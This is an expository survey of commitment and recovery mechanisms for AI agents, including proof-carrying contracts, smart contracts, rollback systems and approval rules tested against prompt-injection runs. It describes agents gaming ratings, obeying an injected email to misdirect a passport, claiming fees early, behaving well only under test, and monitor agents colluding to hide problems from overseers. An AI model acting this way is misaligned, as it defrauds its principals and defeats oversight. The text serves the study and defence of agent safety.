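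Small changes in design can reverse the result. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier than DupocBot's. When CupodBot meets DupocBot, it cooperates and DupocBot defects, so with the payoffs above CupodBot earns nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates while the other side defects. According to the 2022 note on compatibility, proof-based programs from earlier work mostly do cooperate with one another.

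Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because if one firm submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too. Binding cooperation between strangers is therefore possible in program equilibrium, but not guaranteed.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies an alternative in which each program simulates the other instead of proving things about it. A naive version never ends, because each simulated program must in turn simulate the other.

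### Why a language model does not fit the theory

All these results assume that the program a player shows is the program that acts. A firm could show its counterparty a language model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its prompt, then change either before the deal. Schlegel and Sun list such changes among the difficulties with program equilibrium, along with code that nobody can fully inspect.

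A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows how much this matters. In their terms, a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move. Suppose two firms' programs cooperate, and one firm makes an undetectable switch to a program that defects. The other program still cooperates, so the switching firm earns 5 instead of 3, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only stable outcomes in fixed programs are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. The theorem concerns abstract programs, but a prompt that the operator can edit unseen seems to meet its condition.

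Testing the other side's agent instead of reading it doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that can tell a test from a real deal can cooperate in every test and defect in the real deal. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when someone is testing them.

Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation if it concerns the opponent's behaviour. In simulations with eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much a signal reduced uncertainty about an opponent's identity. One set of programs cooperated only when at least 80% sure that the opponent was one they would cooperate with. When a signal about behaviour reduced the uncertainty by 47%, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The exact threshold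 depends on which programs took part, so we can infer little from it about real agents, but the jump suggests that cooperation may appear quite suddenly as agents learn more about each other.

Special hardware can reduce the risk of a switch. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that protects code and data even from the computer's owner. Through *remote attestation*, an outsider can check cryptographically which code is running inside. Schlegel and Sun use this to let an agent commit to forgetting what it has seen, a commitment people cannot make. A buyer's agent could inspect a seller's confidential data inside the sealed environment, which would delete the data if buyer and seller did not agree on a price. Without that commitment, the seller might refuse to show the data, since a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay.

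But Schlegel and Sun cite demonstrated attacks on the hardware that exploit cache timing, speculative execution and patterns of memory access. Attestation also identifies the code without predicting what it will do. If the attested software fetches its prompt from elsewhere, the operator can still change the agent's behaviour. Even if nothing can be changed, someone has to work out from billions of weights whether the model will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their small programs and large neural networks, and hope that research into models' internal computations will help close it.

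Two other approaches avoid proving things about a model. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that then played the games. The commitment is a short program that the other side can read, and the model's weights no longer matter once it has submitted the program. Deceptive strategies emerged alongside cooperative ones even though the code was readable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that language models read the other side's code and judge what it means. This handles differently written programs, but it relies on the model's interpretation, which may be wrong, instead of a proof.

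### Smart contracts and the facts they cannot see

If nobody can be sure what an agent will do, the alternative is to take control of something the agent or its principal cares about. A smart contract is a program that does this with money, which it holds and pays out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Once the two travel firms have paid their deposits into such a contract, neither can take the money back unless the code allows it.

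The contract binds only the money inside it. An agent can still send a false forecast and lose the deposit, so the calculation with F and q still applies. For events on the blockchain itself, such as a payment arriving before a deadline, q is close to 1. It falls short of 1 because the code may contain mistakes and the people who run a blockchain can agree to override a contract, as those running Ethereum did to reverse the losses of the investment fund The DAO.

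The program cannot observe whether a forecast was honest or whether a hotel gave a family its room. It needs a source for that information, usually called an *oracle*, and the deposit works only as well as the oracle does. An oracle that misses breaches lowers q, and one that reports breaches that did not happen raises p. A firm with 4,000 euros at stake may also find it cheaper to bribe the oracle than to keep its promise. Ciliberto and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can show which source an answer came from and how a computer processed it. These methods don't show that the answer is true. An oracle that reads the hotel's own booking system will correctly pass on the entry "guest checked in" even if the receptionist turned the family away.

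Smart contracts are the commitment devices that have been used most in practice. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues say that several million to billions of dollars are at stake in cryptographic devices of this kind. They warn that commitment mechanisms have privacy and integrity problems that users or intermediaries may exploit. Their main examples come from "maximal extractable value", the profit someone can make by choosing which transactions go on a blockchain and in what order. For example, if an agent publicly commits to buy a token at any price up to 100 euros, someone who controls the order of transactions can buy the token first and sell it to the agent for 100.

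### A proof for every call

Proof-Carrying Contracts, a design by Ciliberto and colleagues, extends commitment from money on a blockchain to bookings, documents and ordinary payments. In this design, a program called the Airlock checks a proof before each tool call. The travel contract between the family and the agency shows step by step how this works.

The two sides first write the contract in a formal language. The contract has clauses that must hold at every moment, a goal, and a way to end if the agent does not reach the goal. The clauses limit spending, who receives the passport, and hotel ratings. The spending limit is written as *spent* ≤ 2000, where *spent* is the total the agent has committed to pay. The goal is the three booked nights and the visa. The agency earns the 300-euro escrow, held separately from the travel budget, if the agent reaches this goal.

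Both sides then use remote attestation to check which software the Airlock is running. The Airlock takes custody of the passport and the escrow. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside only through five tools, which rate a hotel, book a hotel, download email, send the passport and claim the fee. The contract starts only if the escrow is in place, the clauses are already satisfied and enough time remains before the deadline. Otherwise, the Airlock returns whatever it has received.

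For each tool call, the Airlock uses the clauses and a *model* of the tool to work out what the agent has to prove. The model is a formal description of everything that may happen while the tool runs. The agent has to show that the clauses hold after every outcome the model allows. If the agent cannot see part of the situation, it has to show this for every possibility that fits what it can see.

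Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros to the first night and wants to book the second for up to 1,000. In the model, the booking can fail, leaving commitments at 900, or succeed, raising them to as much as 1,900. Both totals are within the 2,000 budget, so the budget part of the proof is simple arithmetic. If the limit on the second booking were 1,200 euros, the total could reach 2,100, so no valid proof would exist. The Airlock would refuse the call, even though the hotel might have charged less.

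The agent must also prove that the model covers the call. Otherwise, a call in a situation that the model doesn't describe would have no modelled outcomes, and "every outcome is fine" would be trivially true. The situation may also change while the agent is writing a proof, so each proof covers a stated number of the Airlock's control steps, which are the checks that the Airlock makes between calls. If more steps pass, or another call runs first, the agent needs a new proof.

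The control steps also enforce the refund terms by closing the contract if the consulate refuses the visa or if waiting longer could mean missing the 30-day deadline. To collect the escrow, the agent calls the fee-claiming tool and attaches a proof that it has reached the goal. The Airlock then pays without asking the family.

The paper illustrates this with a session in which the agency's agent misbehaves. The agent requests a rating of the partner hotel that pays commission and gets a 5, but the contract requires at least 7. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5. After receiving an email with instructions to send the passport to an address that is not the consulate's, it tries to do so. Later it claims the fee while the visa is still pending. The Airlock rejects the passport transfer and the early claim because the agent cannot prove the required statements. It does not have to detect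 greed or a malicious email to do this.

The design also partly addresses the problem of payments with unknown outcomes. A payment tool can record each instruction in a protected register before sending it and keep the entry if the request times out, so a payment that goes through an hour late has already been counted against the budget. This is the same precaution as Zhu and Wang's rule of keeping money reserved until the outcome is known.

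The contract does not undo anything, however. If the family's visa is refused, the termination clause returns the 300-euro escrow but does not cancel the hotel bookings. The family could still owe up to 2,000 euros for rooms it cannot use, unless the contract allowed only refundable bookings.

### What the theorems cover and what they assume

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once a contract has started, its clauses hold at every moment until it closes, including while a call is in progress. The proof covers any sequence of requests from any agent, including one that an attacker has taken over. They also prove that a contract of this standard form ends in at most one of three ways: it never starts, it settles after the agent has proved the goal, or the Airlock terminates it for one of the agreed reasons. If a contract with a deadline starts, settlement or termination begins by that deadline.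 They have published versions of the definitions and proofs that the proof assistant Lean can check.

The theorems do not promise that the family gets its trip. An agent that cannot find proofs gets nothing done, and a bank may fail to complete a payment that the Airlock has started. The guarantees also depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the trip |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The proof checker never accepts a false proof. |
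| Coverage | The model of the booking tool includes everything that can happen during a booking, such as an extra fee. |
| Start and control | The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and its own steps never break them. |
| Correct execution | The Airlock follows its published procedure and runs exactly the call whose proof it checked. |
| Fidelity | The records match the world, so a recorded limit of 900 euros means that the hotel cannot charge more. |
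| Adequacy | Keeping the clauses protects what the family wanted to protect. |
| Isolation | The agent cannot act except through the Airlock. |

None of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent, which is the design's main attraction. Someone can check the Airlock and the tools once and then let any agent use them. But the design depends instead on trusting other parties, such as the hotel, the payment company and whoever wrote the tool models. A hotel that adds a charge after the booking can break the fidelity assumption, and no proof by the agent would reveal it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who answers for each assumption before they sign.

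Isolation also needs care if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, because that company receives everything the agent sends to the model, even when the Airlock checks every tool call. In the travel contract, the agent can see emails and bookings but not the passport's contents, so the emails and bookings could reach that company.

Ciliberto and colleagues report no trial with live agents, and the proofs in their sample session are schematic, so it is not known how often an agent would find a valid proof in time or what resources this would take. Proving compliance with the budget clause requires only addition, but no general procedure can decide every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues expect ready-made lemmas, contract templates and AI systems that specialise in proofs to make the work manageable. They also say any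 future test should report completed tasks alongside violations, because a system that rejects every call would never break a contract.

### Wrong contracts and appointed judges

A perfectly enforced contract can still omit something the client needs. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still book the family a hotel in the wrong city. A contractor that wants to minimize effort has a reason to look for such gaps, and strict enforcement protects it because the family cannot withhold the fee.

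The paper's answer is to use more AI agents, which it calls formalizers. A formalizer would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the contract but would annoy the client. Showing the family a trip with mismatched dates that the contract would allow, before it signs, is probably more useful than showing it the formulas. Reviewed templates would help with common tasks. These measures seem likely to catch familiar mistakes, but nobody has yet tested how many they would miss. The formalizer may also misunderstand the family, just as any other agent might.

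Some requirements cannot be reduced to a formula. In the travel contract, a language model rates hotel quality from photos and reviews, using a prompt that both sides fix at signing. Its rating counts as true under the contract, so the proof establishes that the recorded rating is at least 7, not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating.

Ciliberto and colleagues reply that the parties can test the judge on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specify what evidence it sees and limit repeat requests. Recording the first rating stops the agent from asking again until it gets a better one. But an agency with its own copy of the model may still be able to try out different photos in advance and submit the set that scores highest. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand where the photos and reviews will come from. Even with a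 rigorous proof, the reliability of a clause about quality still depends on the judge.

### Commitments that harm others

The mathematics of commitment applies to harmful commitments as well as good ones. Suppose an attacker has copied a firm's customer records and demands 10,000 euros not to publish them. Publication would cost the firm 50,000 euros and bring the attacker nothing except a greater risk of arrest. If the firm refuses to pay, the attacker has no reason to publish, so the firm may refuse. But if the attacker has set up a program that publishes the records unless the money arrives, and nobody can stop it, the firm has to choose between losing 10,000 euros and losing 50,000.

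The firm could protect itself by committing first, for example by making it impossible for its staff to pay a ransom. An attacker who knows this has nothing to gain from the threat. The advantage goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other side knows. If each side commits without knowing the other has, the program publishes the records and the attacker gets no money. Agents could make such races faster, since they can set up and announce a commitment in seconds.

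Deposits can also enforce agreements that harm outsiders. Suppose the two travel firms are instead two hotels, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each hotel would earn 3,000 euros if both kept to the agreement and 5,000 if it alone undercut the other. Without a commitment device, both cut their prices and guests benefit. With a reliable deposit of more than 2,000 euros each, the price-fixing agreement holds for the same reason that the honest exchange of forecasts did. Schlegel and Sun describe a related effect with a single seller. Customers who expect a monopolist to lower its prices later may wait, which limits what it can charge now. If the seller can commit to making no later sales, or to forgetting who has already bought, it can charge more again.

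Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with collusion between AI systems. Some safety methods use one agent to check another or have two agents argue against each other. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both prefer that neither does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and "cooperation" means hiding problems from the people in charge. In their simulations, more transparency between agents generally made this cooperation easier to sustain. They therefore treat what agents can learn about each other as something the designer of a safety method should control. Restricting that information conflicts with commerce, where agents need to learn enough about each other to trade.

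Ciliberto and colleagues accept that their contracts could support threats and harmful coordination. They suggest that access to an Airlock could require extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts, and that the tools it offers could be limited. These measures would work best if a few well-known companies ran the Airlocks. But anyone can host one, because the parties check the software rather than the host, so two hotels that want to fix prices could run their own.

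## Rollback systems tested with injected faults

### Acting first and checking afterwards

The Airlock checks every action before it happens. Other designs let the agent act and repair any damage afterward. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this second approach in *GoEX*. Checking whether a result is right is often easier than understanding an agent's code well enough to approve it before it runs. They compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, though they concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

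Checking an action's results afterwards is only safe if bad results can be reversed, so GoEX offers an undo for the actions that allow one. For a database, it can leave the transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This guarantees that the change can be undone but can make other users wait. For files, it uses Git, which keeps old versions of a folder's contents.

For a web service such as Slack, GoEX has a language model write a call that reverses the first one, unless the developer has supplied such a call. It then records whether the reversal worked, for use the next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong "at most once", but that one mistake could be a large payment. For databases and files, GoEX can first test a model-written reversal on a small copy in an isolated container, but it has no such copy of Slack.

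When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits what the agent can access. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and gives the agent only the credentials for that service. If the user asks for a Slack message, the agent can't access the user's bank account, although it can still send the wrong message.

Patil and colleagues built the software but did not measure how often its reversals work. Later systems have been tested, and several rely less on undoing actions and instead delay some effects until it is clear whether the task has succeeded.

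### How Atomix makes an effect final

Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues that makes refundable reservations at once and holds back the confirmation email, decides call by call what to hold back. Each tool needs an *adapter*, a short piece of code that lists the resources a call may read or change and assigns its effect to a class:

- *Reversible* effects, such as a refundable booking or a change to a database, happen at once. The adapter supplies the compensation.
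- *Bufferable* effects, such as writing a local file, wait until the transaction becomes final. The agent gets a notice that the write is staged.
- *Irreversible* effects, such as an email or a bank transfer, also wait, and the agent gets a notice that the call is in a queue.

Atomix records everything an open transaction reads and changes. Once every call has returned, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) *seals* the transaction. After that, any attempt to add to it aborts the whole transaction. Without a seal, Atomix could release the email before the task had made its last booking.

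A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a *frontier*, for each resource. The orchestrator may raise the frontier of a resource r to a number e only after every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. If transaction T has the number e(T) and touches the resources R(T), it can become final only when

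frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

Suppose two parents each have an agent working on the same hotel reservation. Transaction 5 cancels the reservation. Transaction 6, which read the reservation before the cancellation, tries to extend the stay and email the grandparents, but it has to wait for transaction 5. Atomix then finds that the reservation has changed since transaction 6 read it, so it aborts transaction 6 before the email leaves the queue and tries again from the new state. A third agent renting a car does not have to wait, because each resource has its own frontier.

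When a transaction aborts, Atomix works through its effects in reverse order, discarding those it has held back and compensating for those that have already happened. It then labels the outcome, for example as clean, leaked or unresolved, which is useful because compensations can fail too. In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail 30% of the time, and the labels were right in all 600 trials. With labelling switched off, 36 transactions were treated as clean although they had left effects behind.

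Atomix still relies on a user-supplied rule to check the meaning of transactions. In one test with 22 invalid transactions, it let them all through without such a rule and stopped them all with it.

### Thirty tasks and a 30% fault rate

The main test used the retail part of τ-bench, a simulation in which an agent handles customers' orders through a shop's tools. An agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 30 tasks with each recovery mechanism. Every tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, so a task with ten calls would have about a 3% chance of having no faults. The faults included calls that failed before taking effect, calls that took effect but whose replies were lost, calls that the service received twice, timeouts and failed compensations.

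A task counted as a clean success only if the agent solved it and left no duplicates, leftover effects or unfinished compensations. The table shows the results for Atomix and six alternatives, and for a separate test on emails that should not have been sent.

| Mechanism | How it works | Clean success, 10% faults | Clean success, 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
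| Atomix | Retries, or compensates in reverse order | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | Restores saved progress and runs the calls again | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | Compensates the finished steps | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Try, confirm, cancel | Makes a provisional reservation, then confirms or cancels it | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | Locks the resource and restores old values from a log | 33% | 3% | 0 |
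| Recheck and retry | Checks before writing that the data has not changed | 23% | 7% | not tested |
| No protection | Leaves the agent to cope | 27% | 0% | 500 |

At the 30% fault rate, Atomix succeeded on 17 tasks and checkpoint replay on 16. In a larger comparison, with 114 runs of each system at a 10% fault rate, Atomix succeeded in 59% of runs and checkpoint replay in 54%. Neither difference is statistically significant. By a standard calculation, confirming a five-point gap would take well over a thousand runs of each system.

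Atomix's lead over the other mechanisms comes mostly from one kind of fault. When the only fault was a lost reply after the call had taken effect, at a 10% rate, Atomix scored 63%, checkpoint replay 57% and the others between 20% and 43%. When the only fault was a call that arrived twice, every mechanism scored between 53% and 73%, and the agent with no protection scored highest. Atomix is therefore most useful in the case that causes problems for sagas, where the agent can't tell whether its payment went through.

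The pattern is weaker outside the simulated shop. Mohammadi and colleagues repeated the test at the 30% fault rate on WebArena, where agents use websites, and OSWorld, where they operate a desktop computer. Atomix scored 57% on WebArena and 37% on OSWorld, and checkpoint replay scored 53% and 37%. The mechanism with locks and a log, which had scored only 3% in the shop, reached 48% and 32%.

### Emails that should not go out

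The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is clearer in a test with emails. Mohammadi and colleagues set up a task that ended in an email and made it abort for five different reasons, 100 times each. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails. Checkpoint replay sent 200, because rerunning the calls also resent the email. The saga sent 400, because no compensation can unsend an email. Every mechanism delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that succeeded, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking all emails.

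Two rivals also sent none once they had special code for the email tool. Atomix's claimed advantage over these two is convenience, since it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with 30 or 50. Three rivals also nearly matched Atomix in a test that combined faults, competing agents and irreversible confirmations. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of runs with Atomix were clean, compared with 62% or 63% for the three rivals, each of which involved waiting, rejected work or extra code. Checkpoint replay fell to 25%.

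The result of zero also depends on the adapter classifying the email correctly before the call runs. In a test that deliberately misclassified it, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. An adapter can choose the class from the details of the call, so a booking tool could treat refundable and non-refundable fares differently, but only if the adapter's author thinks to do this. If the adapter marks every flight as reversible, Atomix will buy the family's 900-euro ticket at once and then have no way to compensate for it.

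### Holding back the whole task

Atomix mostly reacts to failures, but a task can do harm even when every call succeeds. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a system outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password that programs use), summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message may reveal the key.

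Cordon handles this by staging the whole task. The agent's file changes go to a *shadow* copy, and its messages and requests to outside services wait in an *outbox*. Cordon also records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the exact key. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole chain against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. If the check fails, it discards the file changes and the outbox.

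For the family's trip, Cordon would hold back both bookings, whereas Atomix would immediately make any booking classed as reversible. With Cordon, a budget rule could catch the 1,600-euro total before the agent contacted the airline or the hotel. But the agent would have to plan the rest of the trip without confirmation numbers, and somebody else might buy the seat while it waited.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led an unprotected agent to break a policy. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In a separate test, rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 checks. That speed applies to restoring local state, since Cordon can't roll back a message it has released. Because the 45 workflows broke known policies, the first test does not show how Cordon would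 handle harm that no written policy covers.

In *LogAct*, a system from Meta (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes each intended action to a shared log, and separate programs called voters can block the action before it runs. The log also lets an agent recover after a crash. On one benchmark, LogAct stopped every unwanted action by the model under test and reduced performance on legitimate work by 3%.

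### Compensation from a log

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that logs each tool call without changing the agent's code. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to compensate the completed calls in reverse order. It then reports what happened to the agent, so the agent can continue from a known state.

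RAC needs to identify which tool undoes another, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. A developer can supply this pair directly, or the tool's provider can declare it through an extra MCP annotation. The annotation would partly fill a gap in MCP, whose existing hints don't specify how to undo an action. If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but it is a risky one because the most dangerous tools are among those without an undo. On the family's trip, RAC would cancel the hotel but skip the non-refundable flight, as if the agent had only searched for it. Atomix would at least label the outcome as unresolved.

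The evaluation compared RAC with the same kind of agent running alone and with SagaLLM, a system in which a language model plans the task and its compensations in advance. On the telecom part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, RAC fully completed the task in 99% of runs, and the other two in 2% or less. The success rates, which also count handing the customer over to a person, were 99% for RAC, 100% for SagaLLM and 45% for the agent alone.

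Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. In the one closest to the family's trip, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC managed this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the plain agent in none. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system, including RAC, failed in all three runs, which the researchers attribute to hallucination. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that a layer like this can't guarantee a clean result while it relies on a model to choose some of the steps.

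A rollback system can also undo far more than it needs to. In a test on a task with a permanently broken machine, SagaLLM, with its limits on planning and text removed, went through ten rounds of replanning and some 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but with real bookings each compensation could be a cancellation with a fee.

### Rewinding the agent but keeping the lesson

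In long tasks, the agent's own early mistakes may matter more than a failed call, because an agent that misreads a problem at the start can spend hours building on the error. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent return to an earlier state. Before each decision the language model makes, the software saves the agent's working text and the files in its workspace. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses from a list of these checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened after it. It also writes a note on what it has learned, such as an explanation that turned out to be wrong. The software then restores the text and files from the chosen checkpoint and adds the note.

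When AgentRewind restores an agent to a checkpoint, it does not undo network requests or changes to outside services. It does not rerun calls from before the checkpoint, so those effects do not happen twice. But the agent's working text no longer records effects from after the checkpoint, so the agent can repeat them.

Zhuang and colleagues assembled 82 engineering tasks to test the system, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each attempt, the agent learns only the first requirement it has not met. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it carried on after each failure. With AgentRewind, both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version finished with higher success rates than under any of three alternatives: carrying on, starting again with notes from earlier attempts, and having another model veto unsafe actions. The agents that carried on stopped improving first. With GPT-5.4, the veto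 did markedly worse than no intervention.

AgentRewind leaves the agent to notice that it is stuck. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, instead have a separate reviewer, also a language model, decide whether to go back. The agent can ask for a review, and the software schedules others in case the agent overlooks a problem. At each review that lets the agent continue, the reviewer sets an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review follows after

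L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. If the limits are 4 and 20 steps, for example, an urgency of 0.75 leads to a new review after 8 steps, and an urgency of 0 leaves the agent alone for 20.

If the reviewer decides to go back, a language model first narrows the search to the part of the run that probably caused the failure, then looks there for the latest checkpoint at which the cause is absent. For example, if an agent deletes a configuration file at step 12 and finds at step 30 that the program won't start, restoring the checkpoint from step 20 wouldn't help, because the file was already missing. Restoring the one from just before the deletion brings the file back and keeps the first eleven steps of work.

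The system then keeps the agent's goal, general facts it has learned about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the last failure. It discards claims about the current state because the rollback may have made them false. For example, an agent that installed a program after the checkpoint should no longer believe the program is there.

Yu and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks with several language models and report that it raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points. They also prove that the best policy in their framework does at least as well as the best one under more restricted kinds of rollback. This is nearly true by definition, since a policy with more options can ignore the extra ones, and it doesn't show that a language model will choose the right checkpoint.

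Sorting memories this way makes sense when the rollback restores the whole environment, but it could cause problems with the family's trip. "The flight is booked" looks like a claim about the current state, so the system would drop it or keep it only as something that happened in an earlier attempt. But the airline still has the 900 euros, which is what the agent most needs to remember. An agent that works with outside services would need a separate record of effects that no rollback has reversed.

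Rolling back can also do harm even when no external systems are involved. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others, and success rises when a separate component decides when to intervene.

### Undoing what an agent remembers

Many agents also keep a long-term memory of facts and preferences from earlier conversations. An error there can affect every later task, and an attacker may plant one on purpose. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory each time the agent writes to it. For instance, when the agent records that a user has moved to New York, the system saves a new version with a short description of the change.

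The user can then ask for an undo in ordinary language. ChronoMem searches the descriptions for the version that the user seems to mean and makes it the active one. From then on, the agent can read only that version. This is meant to make the agent answer questions as if the later updates had never happened. Su and colleagues test this with long conversations and follow-up questions, and report that ChronoMem does substantially better than prompting the agent to disregard the updates.

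Because each snapshot covers the whole memory, the undo also removes correct facts that the agent learned later. ChronoMem does not try to reverse actions the agent has already taken in outside services, such as sending a parcel to the New York address.

The survey *Always-On Agents* calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored state. It also says an agent must account for purchases and other outside commitments, so that someone can trace each one to the memory or permission behind it. This gives the operator a reason to keep old versions of the state after an undo, because without them nobody could explain an earlier action, such as sending a parcel to New York.

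### Artificial faults and rebuilt rivals

The gains in these tests depend heavily on how the faults arrive. In the main test of Atomix, each call failed or succeeded independently of the others. At a 10% fault rate, Atomix reached 73% clean success and the agent without protection 27%. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried bursts of three faults in a row, at an average rate of about 12%. Most of the advantage then disappeared, with Atomix at 67% and the unprotected agent at 60%. They explain that bursts give each task fewer separate occasions to go wrong. Bursts may be the more realistic pattern, because a real service that goes down often stays down for a while.

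Most of the competing systems are also reconstructions. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their own versions of the competing mechanisms inside one test program instead of running the products that use them. This makes the comparison more uniform, but a production system may handle errors that a short reimplementation does not. Perera and colleagues could not get the published SagaLLM code to work and received no reply from its authors, so they repaired it themselves. The defences that Cordon outperformed were also adaptations. In each case, the people who rebuilt the competing system were also promoting their own, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

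The samples are small. Atomix's 57% comes from 30 tasks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 75%. The website test used only ten different tasks, and the desktop test used seven. The email result is more precise, since 0 out of 500 puts the upper limit at 0.74%, but it comes from one scripted workflow with five kinds of failure.

The tests of Atomix also used older models, from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less protection from some faults. In Li's experiments, recent models rarely made duplicates when only the reply was lost, the fault that gave Atomix its largest lead. Its advantage over an unprotected agent might therefore be smaller today, at least for services where the agent can look up what happened. But the same models often made duplicates when the first request was still on its way, so they still need support from the tools.

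None of these tests combines an agent's own mistake with an effect outside its control. The tests of Atomix and RAC involve outside effects, but the researchers caused the failures. AgentRewind was tested on mistakes the agents made themselves, but in workspaces the software can restore completely. The family's trip combines both conditions, because the agent misjudges the budget by itself and the airline keeps the money.

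## Tests of stopping before an irreversible action

No rollback system can recover the family's 900 euros once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, so something has to stop the purchase first. A rule outside the agent can hold certain tool calls until a person approves them, or the agent can use its own judgement and stop or ask if it notices a problem in time.

### Sorting tool calls by what the principal could recover

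A rule that held every call would make the agent useless, so the rule needs a criterion for which calls to hold. Waghmare and Sufi sort calls into five *Reversibility Classes* by what the principal could recover if the call went through as requested. The examples from the family's trip are added here for illustration.

| Class | What the principal can recover | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
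| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act | Comparing fares |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Booking a hotel that allows cancellation for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Something, but only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Changing who can log in to the family's travel account |
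| R4, irreversible | Nothing | Never act alone | Buying the non-refundable flight, emailing the itinerary |

A call belongs in R1 only if it meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration (a full record, the power to write it back, and no outside observer). A call with several effects gets the class of its worst effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. An operator can lower a call's class by recording a reason, except when the call discloses something to outsiders. If the reason is a saved copy, the software doesn't make the copy, but it needs confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs.

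By default, the software asks a person before any call in R2, R3 or R4. On the family's trip, it makes three requests, for the flight, the hotel and the email. The family could catch the overspending at the second request, but only if that request shows the running total.

The draft register of 536 tools puts 31 in R1 (restorable), 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and the rest in R0 or R4. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools and agreed with only about half of the labels rated. The most striking disagreement was over R1. The sample included all 31 of the register's R1 tools, but Sufi put only two tools in that class, and put 65 in R4, where the register had 34. Wrongly labelling a tool R1 is risky because an agent can then use it to change something without asking first.

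The review can't show which labels are right. Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. In one suggestion, the AI system classed a browser search tool as having no effect because it had overlooked the tool's option to write to a file.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi applied their rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to find out what the rule would have stopped. The runs came from τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation, and AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. There were 1,209 harmless runs and 949 with an attack. The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could link the attack to a particular call.

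Their rule includes a *session guard*. Once an agent has read any data, the guard assigns R4 to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table compares their rule with simpler ones.

| Rule | Attack actions held, of 29 | Approval requests in harmless runs | Successful harmless runs without a request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
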